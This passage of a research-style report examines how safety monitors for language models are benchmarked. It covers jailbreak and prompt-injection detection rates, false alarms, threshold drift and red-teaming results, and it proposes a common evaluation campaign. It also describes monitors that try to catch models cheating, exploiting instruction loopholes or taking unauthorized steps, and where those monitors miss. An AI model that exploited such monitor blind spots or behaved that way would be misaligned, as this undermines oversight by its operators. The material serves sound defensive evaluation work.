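Specialized monitors had caught up on content moderation with the general-purpose models that beat them in 2025, but they still trailed on jailbreaks, mainly because of false alarms. The harmless prompts in the jailbreak test were innocent requests disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. Specialized detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of these harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

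Some of that gap comes from how disguised requests are labeled. A vendor could argue that anyone who disguises a request has a bad motive, so the detector should flag the disguise. Waibl and colleagues count only requests with harmful intent. An evaluator has to choose between these rules before the test, because they disagree on whether flagging a disguised but harmless request is an error.

No system did well enough on these prompts to be useful where harm is rare. Mistral Large 3 had the highest break-even β, about 11, detecting 68.2% of attacks and flagging 6.1% of harmless prompts. Its β would be higher on normal traffic, because ordinary users seldom disguise innocent requests. Newer or larger models from the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms rather than detecting more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for its predecessor, at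 nearly the same detection rate.

The jailbreak test has 19,049 prompts in four datasets, but they are far from independent. The largest dataset applies hundreds of combinations of disguises to just ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence. The team widened its intervals to account for this repetition. On that dataset, GPT-5.2 detected 94.8% of 8,233 attacks, with an interval from 90.1% to 99.6%. About 84 independent prompts would give an interval of the same width. The team gives no interval for the false-alarm rate on this dataset because all 836 harmless prompts contain the same sentence.

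A single average over attacks would be as misleading here as in TrojAI, because for one technique, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks.

The result reversed again for prompt injection. A specialized detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a break-even β of about 300, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. But the team had asked those models to look for harm, and a planted instruction may be harmless in itself, so a prompt about injection might have narrowed the gap.

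### The same monitor with false-alarm rates of 0% and 46%

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 openly available monitors on 79,331 samples. The 35,938 harmless samples are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by the rule of 30. The monitor with the highest detection rate was again a Qwen3Guard model, the 4B version. It caught 84.0% of the harmful samples, but the published results imply that it also flagged 46% of the harmless ones.

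In BELLS-O, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard flagged none of the harmless requests and the 0.6B version flagged 0.7%, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Both tests also counted the monitor's middle label, "controversial", as a flag. But the tests differ in their harmless items. Those in BELLS-O are unmistakably innocent, while those used by Harsh and colleagues all come from one collection of naturally occurring text, which a program had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as harmful and the rest as harmless.

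Many of the monitor's errors may therefore be disagreements with that program about borderline text. Moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the share of harmful samples in the benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5%, so about two thirds of all samples change label. The best three monitors stay in the same order by detection rate, which supports the ranking but gives little information about the size of either error. Even a large enough sample can have labels too uncertain to measure the intended rate.

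The results also depend on how "controversial" is treated. Counting it as harmless lowers the detection rate from 84.0% to 46.8% and the false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%. These are two operating points of one detector. Harsh and colleagues prefer the one with the higher detection rate because they rank monitors by that rate, arguing that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. A program that flags everything would rank first by this measure, and its F1 of 0.71 on this data would be higher than that of eight of the 14 monitors.

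The paper's main table and error charts also imply different false-alarm rates for most of the monitors other than Qwen3Guard. In several cases the rates differ by more than ten percentage points.

Using harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from harmful ones can also lower the detection rate if the evaluator holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares four safety classifiers, with thresholds set so that 99% of the harmless prompts pass. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, a larger version of ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source. When the harmless prompts merely sounded dangerous, it caught 15–31%. WildGuard, another classifier, caught at least 97.5% in both cases.

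These figures also suggest a reason for ShieldGemma's 82% miss rate in BELLS-O. There it gave its own verdicts and hardly ever flagged anything, so some of the misses may be calibration loss that a lower threshold would remove. This is only a guess, because the two tests used different models and prompts, and there is no way to check it because BELLS-O collected verdicts instead of scores.

### Thresholds drift on real users' prompts

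Operators usually run the detector on some harmless prompts and set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined how such a threshold performs with real users.

One study tested four detectors that read a chat model's internal signals, and a simpler one that looks for improbable text, on four older open chat models. It set the detectors' thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to two collections of prompts that people had actually sent to chatbots. On one collection, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. On the other, the rate for MTK, the detector studied most closely, was between 11.6% and 27.2%.

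Chance explains some of this, since an unlucky draw of only 200 prompts to set the threshold could produce a true false-alarm rate of about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. When the team set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate was lower than with Dolly, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the sample size.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. The table shows both effects for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the chat model's activations. Detection rates are averaged over 12 families of published jailbreaks.

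| Chat model | False alarms on real prompts, threshold from Dolly (target 5%) | Attacks detected, threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, threshold from real prompts (target 5%) | Attacks detected, threshold from real prompts (target 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

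If a developer reported only the second column of numbers with a promised 5% false-alarm rate, the report would describe an operating point that doesn't exist on real traffic. Accepting the lower detection rates is still the better choice when attacks are rare. On Llama 2, the break-even β rises from 4.8 with the Dolly threshold to about 30 with the strictest threshold.

The 41.6% on Llama 3 is the highest average that any of the four internal detectors reached at the 1% target, although areas under the ROC curve went as high as 0.962. Detection could also change abruptly with the threshold: on Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one attack family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Reporting only one of these points would give a misleading picture of how well the detector works against that family.

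The measured false-alarm rates at the 1% target are rough because each is based on 500 prompts, and so on about five false alarms. The detection rates are probably too high because the attacks were public and nobody had adapted them to the detectors.

Some detectors compare prompts with a bank of examples, and their results depend on which examples the bank contains. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of MTK's 1,600 examples with prompts resembling one attack family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The random seed that picks the examples also affected detection. MTK's released settings ranked first or second among about 50 seeds for every chat model. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about the reason, but a published result near the top of its range is likely to be lower when someone else repeats the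 test.

Researchers often have a program judge whether a chat model's reply was harmful. When the team checked 40 replies that such a program had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them to do harm. The team therefore measured how many attack prompts the detectors caught and made no claim about how much harm the detectors prevented. The audit was small and its standard strict, but even a much milder standard would leave doubt about miss rates computed from automatic labels.

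### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method that allows for bad luck in setting a threshold. It applies the method to monitors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold, and the whole conversation counts as one trial.

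Suppose an operator has $n$ harmless conversations and a candidate threshold flags $k$ of them. The observed rate is $k/n$, but the method requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The extra 1 stands for the next conversation, which the operator hasn't seen and which might be a false alarm too. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place when all $n+1$ are ranked by suspicion. With 199 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine.

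This keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over many operators who each draw their own sample, but an individual operator's rate could still exceed ε. A stricter version limits the chance of that, for example to 5%. To guarantee a rate of 1%, the first version needs at least 99 harmless conversations and the stricter one 299. For 0.05%, the refusal rate Anthropic reports, they need 1,999 and about 5,990. At these minimum sizes the threshold can't flag a single conversation in the sample, so most operators would want several times as many to keep a useful detection rate.

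In the experiments, the false-alarm rates stayed within their limits, and the simple threshold did about as well as more elaborate methods. But the guarantee doesn't make a weak detector stronger. When Llama Guard scored conversations between human attackers and a chatbot, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. The false-alarm limits were also loose, ranging from 5% to 50% in one experiment.

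The method assumes that the sample and the later traffic come from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail, and no correction for sample size would have fixed a threshold set on Dolly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) addresses this problem with a procedure for deciding how strong a claim about a monitor's alarms an evaluation can support.

The assumption is even weaker for misses, because attackers change how they write in response to a monitor, while ordinary users usually don't. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a prompt that turns a general-purpose model into a monitor whose miss rate stays below a chosen limit, with a stated confidence. A guarantee based on last month's attacks covers next month's only if the attackers haven't changed their methods.

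### Monitors that watch the model itself

The monitors described so far look for harmful users or answers. Developers also use language models to check whether another model is cheating at its task or misleading the user. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of this kind on 3,010 samples. The samples come in pairs, with one bad and one acceptable response to the same kind of task, so a monitor can't succeed by learning which topics are risky.

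The miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. This pattern would appear if many of the models had similar ability but different thresholds. In that case, a ranking by either rate alone would mostly reflect how readily a model raises an alarm. The wording of the instructions also shifted the balance between misses and false alarms. When a monitor had to quote evidence for its alarms, it missed fewer open safety violations but flagged more innocent responses.

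Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of misbehavior. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate rose from 49% to 86% on coding tasks where a model had exploited a loophole in its instructions, which the training had not covered. After training on the full dataset of 153,581 samples, the miss rate on loopholes was still 70%. A test that drew its examples from the same source as the training data would have shown only the improvement.

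When a model works through a long task, the timing of an alarm also matters. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the exact step at which a coding program first does something unauthorized. One monitor, a set of 847 fixed rules, flagged 86% of the runs that contained a violation. In those runs, only 23% of its alarms came at the violation or within three steps after it, about what random timing would achieve. More than three quarters came before the violation. The usual scoring, with one verdict per run, counts these false alarms as detections.

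StepShield's main test set is also closer to real conditions than most. Only 8.1% of its 7,935 runs are bad, compared with half of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench. The share of bad runs affects precision and F1, which many tests of monitors still report.

### What Anthropic has published about its own system

None of these tests includes Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, because the company runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. Unlike the public tests, Anthropic's published figures cover false alarms on real traffic and attacks by people who could see the system's response and try again.

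*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier on the input reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding another on the output reduced it to 0.5%.

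The red teamers attacked an early version that refused too much for practical use. The team then built an improved version, which had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on traffic to Claude under the rules used for the red teaming. The version proposed for deployment increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The hours of red teaming and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had specifically attacked the improved version, so its results may not be representative.

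*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the 2026 system underwent more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and uses a fortieth of the computation needed by a simpler classifier that reads the whole exchange. The 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05% is less than a seventh of the increase in refusals reported in 2025. Anthropic measured each system's refusal rate in its first week on production traffic, so differences in traffic between the two weeks may explain some of the change.

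The paper also compares four systems by the number of serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries and by the average hours needed to find one. These figures come close to measuring the effort an attacker needs to get through, which ASVspoof and the GenAI pilot did not measure. The count covers only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those using the program for something else. This is sensible, though it could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely set off the classifier.

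Real traffic is plentiful but unlabeled, so a refusal rate measured on it doesn't show how many refusals were correct. The attack success rate in red teaming depends on who the red teamers were and what they had tried before. Another company couldn't run its monitor on the same traffic or against the same red teamers, so neither rate can be used to compare the two companies' monitors.

### Hidden prompts and official guidance

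Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden prompts reserved for official tests. But the benchmark grades the chatbot's replies, so it can't separate what a monitor contributes from what the model would have refused anyway. It also doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would get the highest grade.

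The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. It asks a developer to state what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify its conclusion. Because the evidence has to concern the safeguards actually in use, following the principles would have exposed the mismatch in Anthropic's 2025 figures. But the institute leaves error rates, sample sizes and test data to each developer, so two companies could follow the principles and have results that nobody can compare.

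The table lists these efforts alongside the NIST speaker evaluations. For comparison, a test at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs 30,000 independent harmless items under the rule of 30.

| Test | Declared cost function | Hidden data | Compulsory calibration | Harmless items | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST speaker evaluations | Yes | Labels only | Yes | 5.9 million in 2021, from 182 people | Since 1996 |
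| BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues | No, four separate measures | No, available on request | No | 300 ordinary requests, 1,945 jailbreak-style | Third version since 2024 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | No, limits of 1% and 5% false alarms | No | No | 500 from each set of real users | No |
| Harsh and colleagues | No, ranked by detection rate | No | No | 35,938, labeled automatically | No |
| AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | 1,505 | No |
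| StepShield, Felicia and colleagues | No | No | No | 7,296 | No |
| Anthropic's own tests | No | Private to the company | No | A week of traffic, unlabeled | Two published generations |
| AILuminate | No | Yes | No | None scored for false alarms | New versions |

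## An evaluation plan for language-model monitors

The example plan below combines parts from NIST's campaigns and the current tests of monitors, which supply most of what a common test needs. No organization has adopted the plan, and a real organizer would revise the numbers after a dry run.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trial | One conversation between a user and a chatbot, which the monitor reads message by message |
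| Target | A conversation that violates at least one of six written harm policies |
| Score | A log-likelihood ratio after every message, of which the highest counts |
| Main measure | Average of the normalized costs at β = 10, 100 and 1,000 (thresholds 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91) |
| Harmful trials | 7,200, with 600 in each of 12 partitions (six kinds of harm, each stated plainly or disguised) |
| Harmless trials | 300,000 real conversations, 75,000 in each of four languages |
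| Development data | 1,200 harmful and 60,000 harmless conversations, with labels |
| Software | Containers on the host's machines, without a network connection |
| Limits | One standard graphics processor, with a fast class (0.3 seconds per message) and a slow class (3 seconds) |
| Optional tracks | Remote monitors, agent sessions, monitor and chatbot together, attack building |
| Results | Both error rates at all three thresholds, with product names and versions |

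### What counts as a trial

Single messages are the easiest trials to label, but an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. Testing on single messages also understates how often false alarms interrupt users, because a live monitor makes a new decision after every message. If each harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the monitor will interrupt about 1% of harmless ten-message conversations.

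Agent sessions are at the other extreme, because a model works through a long task and may take hundreds of actions. One verdict per session gives little information. Felicia and colleagues found that most of a rule set's alarms in bad runs came before anything had gone wrong. Agent sessions therefore have their own track, where annotators mark the first unauthorized step and the host reports when each alarm came.

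The conversation is a workable medium-sized unit for testing a monitor. The monitor receives the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, then the messages from both sides in order. It doesn't receive later messages, the user's account history or the chatbot's internal activations. Account history would help a real monitor, but it differs between companies and is hard to share without identifying people.

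Each conversation takes its highest score, because an operator using a given threshold would have stepped in as soon as any score crossed it. In harmful conversations, annotators mark the message that first violates a policy. If that message is a request, the monitor can still raise an alarm on the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The host therefore ignores all scores after that reply, and if the first alarm comes later, it counts as a miss. An alarm before the violation counts as a hit. Random alarms could earn hits under this rule, but not many if the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations.

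### Policies, labels and the "unclear" class

The six harms are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, self-harm, violent extremism and harassment. With the plan, the host publishes a written policy for each harm, including examples of what is allowed and what is forbidden. The weapons policy might forbid synthesis routes, quantities and ways to get controlled ingredients, but allow history, first aid and an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body. Vendors' own policies will differ, so early publication gives vendors time to adapt their monitors, for instance by putting the policy text into the monitor's prompt.

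The policies must also specify how to treat a harmless request in disguise. This plan counts it as harmless, so flagging it is a false alarm. Ordinary users write role-play, mix languages and paste in odd formatting, and they would resent a monitor that blocked them for it.

Three annotators label each harmful conversation independently. If the annotators disagree, two senior adjudicators and a subject specialist discuss the conversation and write down their reasons. If they can't agree either, the conversation goes into an "unclear" class that the host leaves out of the cost calculation.

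Chemistry will probably supply many unclear cases. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with NIST's AI center. The questions are realistic and deliberately ambiguous, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and their judgments of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Such questions deserve study, but a miss rate on them would depend heavily on whose judgment the host adopted.

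Leaving out unclear cases makes the test easier than real use, possibly by a lot. Suppose 6,000 of the 300,000 real conversations are unclear and a monitor flags a quarter of them. It would raise 1,500 alerts on them, about five times the 294 it would raise on the other 294,000 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The host therefore also publishes how many unclear conversations each monitor flagged.

Labeling the real conversations is a bigger problem because there are so many. At one minute each, three annotators would need 15,000 hours in total. But the host can't assume that all the conversations are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the set contains about 30 harmful ones. If a monitor correctly flagged them all, the test would wrongly count those 30 flags as false alarms, a rate of 0.01%, which equals the lowest rate the test is meant to measure.

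The spam track's method of checking only disagreements works well here. After the monitors have run, annotators check every conversation that any monitor scored above 2.30, the lowest threshold. If 20 monitors each flag 0.5% of the conversations, annotators check at most 30,000, a tenth of the set. This shortcut made the spam filters look slightly better than they were, but it biases the results much less under this plan, because a harmful conversation that no monitor flags can't count as a false alarm, and the miss rate is measured on a separate set. The host should mix in some unflagged conversations so that annotators don't assume everything they see is suspicious. If a monitor enters later, annotators need to do another round of checks for it.

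### Three values of β

The plan assumes that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, and it surely varies between products, but the figure is plausible. Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05% of production traffic, so the harmful traffic it caught was at most 1/2,000 of the total.

Suppose also that a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm. The normalized cost then has

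$$\beta = \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{0.9999}{0.0001} \approx 100$$

which is almost the same as the 99 at one of NIST's two operating points in 2024. At this β, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless conversations does as much damage as it could possibly prevent.

The cost ratio is the most uncertain number. A missed recipe for a nerve agent is far worse than a missed insult, and operators will disagree about how bad each one is. A cost ratio of 1,000 gives a β of about 10, a ratio of 100 gives about 100, and a ratio of 10 gives about 1,000. NIST used a β close to 10 until 2008, close to 1,000 in 2010, and close to 100 in 2016 and 2024.

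Teams submit log-likelihood ratios, so the host can apply all three thresholds to one set of scores. Using three points also exposes scores that suit only one of them. Suppose the team behind the example detector from the calibration section doubles every correct score and then subtracts 4.61. At β = 100 the decisions stay the same, but at the other two points the damage shows:

| | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1,000 | Average |
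|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Doubled, then shifted to suit β = 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

A team could still pass with scores that take only four values, one for each interval created by the three thresholds. Such scores would work for an operator at any of the three points but not for one at β = 30, so the host also plots each monitor's cost over the whole range of β.

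Averaging the three costs gives more influence to β = 1,000, where costs are higher. This seems acceptable for a ranking if the host also publishes each cost separately.

A log-likelihood ratio also needs a defined population of targets. In this plan, that population is an equal mix of the 12 partitions, so half of the harmful conversations are disguised. An operator who mostly sees undisguised harmful requests should recalibrate the scores, which will be somewhat inaccurate for that mix.

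### How many conversations

Doddington's rule of 30 errors gives the minimum sizes:

| Rate to measure | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% misses | 600 harmful in each partition |
| 0.1% false alarms | 30,000 harmless |
| 0.01% false alarms | 300,000 harmless |

The third row matters because of β = 1,000. At that value, a monitor that flags more than 0.1% of harmless conversations is worse than no monitor, so every useful monitor would produce fewer than 30 false alarms on 30,000 harmless trials. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of harmful conversations and flags 0.01% of harmless ones, which gives it a cost of 0.50. The 95% interval on that cost is about ±0.04 with 300,000 harmless trials and ±0.11 with 30,000. Many pairs of monitors would be indistinguishable in the smaller test.

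Each language has 75,000 harmless conversations, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The host can therefore notice a monitor that works well in English but flags too many harmless conversations in another language. Each of the 12 harmful partitions has 150 conversations per language. The total of 1,800 per language is enough to compare languages overall, but not within a single kind of harm.

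The trials have to be close to independent, so ideally each real conversation comes from a different person. If the host can't recruit 300,000 people, it could recruit fewer and take up to five conversations from each. If the errors on one person's conversations have a correlation of 0.05, taking five per person increases the variance by a factor of 1.2, so 360,000 conversations from 72,000 people would be about as precise as 300,000 from different people.

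Rewording is much more wasteful. If writers make three versions of each harmful request and the errors on those versions have a correlation of 0.5, a partition needs 1,200 conversations, made from 400 different requests, to be as informative as 600 independent ones. The writers could instead reach 600 by writing 200 more requests, which would take less effort than writing 800 rewordings.

The development set is smaller because it is mainly for calibration. Its 60,000 harmless conversations would produce about 30 false alarms at a rate of 0.05%. Teams will need to add their own data to calibrate well at the strictest threshold. The development set also leaves out some attack families, so the test measures how well monitors detect unfamiliar ones.

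### Real users' conversations

Harmless trials have to come from real users, because thresholds set on curated prompts held up badly in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. The simplest lawful way to get them is for a chatbot company to ask a random sample of users whether the host may have one particular past conversation, and to remove names and addresses if they agree. Because the company picks the conversation at random after it took place, users can't behave well for the test or donate only their best questions.

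People asked to share their conversations for a test can refuse, and they will more often withhold those about illness, sex, debt or crime. These are also the conversations most likely to set off a monitor by mistake, so refusals make the measured false-alarm rate too low. Suppose 10% of harmless conversations are sensitive, and a monitor flags 0.5% of them and 0.05% of the rest. Its false-alarm rate across all harmless conversations is 0.095%. If four in five people with a sensitive conversation refuse and everyone else agrees, the test will show a rate of about 0.06%.

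To check for this, the plan includes private sites, as the spam track did. Two or more companies keep a random sample of their traffic in-house, run the same containers on it, and share only counts. Because each company's own staff check the flagged conversations, its product is left out of the results from its site. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces joint research on methods for cases where data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data held by other organizations. The agreement covers research and voluntary standards, so an organizer shouldn't count on a finished service yet.

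Using real harmless conversations creates a second problem. Few real harmful ones are available, so most will come from hired writers and red teamers, and a monitor could score well by recognizing the writers instead of the harm. A Mistral model in BELLS-O apparently recognized text from a related model in much the same way. The plan therefore has the same writers produce 3,000 ordinary harmless conversations with the same chatbots, which don't count toward the detection cost. A monitor that flags 0.1% of real traffic should flag about three of them. If it flags 60, its low miss rate may come partly from recognizing the writers.

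### Hazardous content

The weapons partitions need conversations that look as if they contain dangerous instructions. A specialist replaces the critical steps in the chatbot's answers with plausible but useless ones, and makes similar changes to harmless chemistry answers so that a monitor can't identify the targets by the alterations. Replacing the steps reduces the damage from a leak, but an attacker may still learn from the requests which questions to ask.

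The host keeps this material at a separate site and records everyone who opens it. Teams submit their monitors as containers, which the host runs offline. TrojAI teams received a log when their software crashed, but here a crash log could leak test conversations. Teams therefore receive only error rates and a code from a fixed list, and they debug their containers on the development set.

DualChem is a recent precedent for holding such questions back. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that a key aim was to keep the data away from the models. DualChem's 600 questions would be numerous enough for one partition, although many would end up in the unclear class.

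### Software, speed and price

The remote track is for vendors that won't hand over their models or whose monitors are too large for one machine. The host sends them conversations under a contract that forbids keeping any, and never reuses those conversations. To limit the loss of test data, this track has 30,000 harmless trials and leaves out the weapons partitions. It can measure false-alarm rates of about 0.1%, which is useful at β = 10 and 100 but too coarse at 1,000. The host also runs several containers on the remote trials to check whether these trials are easier than the main set.

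Without speed limits, a large ensemble of models would probably win, since combining detectors worked well in both TrojAI and NIST's test of face-attack detectors. The fast (0.3-second) and slow (3-second) classes separate small specialized monitors like Qwen3Guard, which are suited to reading every message, from large general-purpose models like GPT-5.2, which are suited to giving a second opinion. The host sends messages at a steady rate so that teams can't lower the price by using large batches, which would make users wait.

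Price matters more when harm is rare, because operators pay mostly to score harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard costs 13 cents per 1,000 requests without batching. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor at that price that scores ten messages per conversation costs about $13 for every harmful conversation it encounters. A monitor that is ten times as expensive costs $130. The host publishes the cost per harmful conversation next to the error rates and leaves the trade-off to operators.

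Labor is the main expense. At the same price and speed, one pass over all 307,200 conversations costs roughly $400 in computing and takes a week on one machine, or less than a day on ten.

### The monitor with its chatbot, and attackers who go last

In the tandem track, the host pairs each monitor with an open-weight chatbot and counts only the harmful answers that the chatbot gives and the monitor misses, following the logic of ASVspoof's tandem cost. Monitors that read a chatbot's internal activations can't take part in the main test, but they can enter this track because the chatbot's weights are open.

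Monitors are still useful because chatbots answer some harmful requests. FedScoop reports that in most scenarios the models in the DualChem study answered a question even when they recognized that it could serve a harmful purpose. But suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests. Harmful answers then occur in 1 conversation in 100,000, and with the same cost ratio of 100, β rises from 100 to 1,000. A company whose chatbot refuses most harmful requests therefore needs a monitor with far fewer false alarms than the share of harmful requests alone would suggest.

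The sample would also shrink, because only 720 of the 7,200 harmful requests would get a harmful answer. A monitor that missed 5% of those answers would let 36 through, which is enough to estimate an overall miss rate but not a separate rate for each of the 12 partitions.

A miss rate on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker will do. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average and would succeed within 50 attempts 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals but may also keep hitting the same obstacle. The attack track therefore directly measures how many attempts attackers need.

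Teams submit their monitors and can't change them afterward. Vetted attack teams then have two weeks and up to 1,000 attempts per monitor for each kind of harm except weapons. An attempt succeeds only if the chatbot gives an answer that annotators judge to violate the policy, so a prompt that evades the monitor but gets a useless answer doesn't count. The host reports the median number of attempts to the first success. A median works even if some attack teams never succeed, because they count as needing more than 1,000 attempts.

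This lets the attackers go last, which they do not do in ASVspoof or the GenAI pilot. Vendors then see the successful attacks before anyone else, and the host adds those attacks to the next development set.

### Should organizations build their own tests?

NIST has also published a draft that takes a different approach, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It presents a four-stage method for an organization to design an assessment around its own goals. The organization puts its AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to what the organization wants to measure. A notice from the American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes this as a way to avoid relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments on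 the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

The case for testing monitors on an organization's own traffic is strong. A school and a bank have different users, policies and costs, and neither has the six policies of the specimen plan. A monitor could rank first in the campaign and still annoy the bank's customers. Tests on the bank's own traffic would reveal this problem, which a common test might miss.

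But a single organization can't easily test for misses. At a prior of 1 in 10,000, it would have to search 6 million of its own conversations to find 600 harmful ones, and 72 million to find 7,200. It would also need a reliable way to recognize them, which is what it is trying to buy. Every operator has plenty of harmless conversations, though, so it makes sense for the campaign to measure misses and compare products, and for each operator to measure false alarms on its own traffic and set its own β. The log-likelihood ratios make this division possible.

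Home-made tests, such as the current tests of monitors, are also hard to compare. NIST's AI center says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Neither kind of test replaces measurement after release. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any measurement of an AI system in use. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. It concludes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that can't capture real use, and that validated methods for measuring deployed systems are still at an early stage.

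Rao and colleagues' six categories range from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society. The specimen plan covers only part of one category, security against attacks and misuse. They also list detecting drift as a challenge and how often to measure as an open question. For a monitor's false alarms, an operator could start by checking a few hundred flagged conversations each week, since that requires no new method.

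### Who could run it

The host needs experience with hidden data, permission to hold dangerous material, no monitor of its own to sell, and the freedom to publish embarrassing results. Each candidate lacks at least one of these.

NIST's evaluation staff have by far the most experience, and the new AITE testbed already accepts outside models and confidential data. The agency's AI center knows more about dangerous uses of language models, but it may not be free to publish. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. The center was expected to continue testing internally.

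Later reporting supports this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked center officials to report informally to one of its offices. Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the research be published (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why the center had been unable to publish its assessments.

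The reported order concerns the center's model reviews, not NIST as a whole. NIST opened AITE in July and issued the TEVV-Athlon draft in August, and Scale published DualChem, its joint work with the center, in October. Still, the government's broader approach to AI testing is not encouraging for a campaign that depends on open rules. The executive order calls for a classified process to test models' cyber capabilities, according to Senator Budd's office, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

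According to the AP story, Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of the American center, which gets $10 million a year. The institute has also published principles for evaluating safeguards, so it knows the subject. American companies might hesitate to send it containers, although their own government's plans are not much more predictable.

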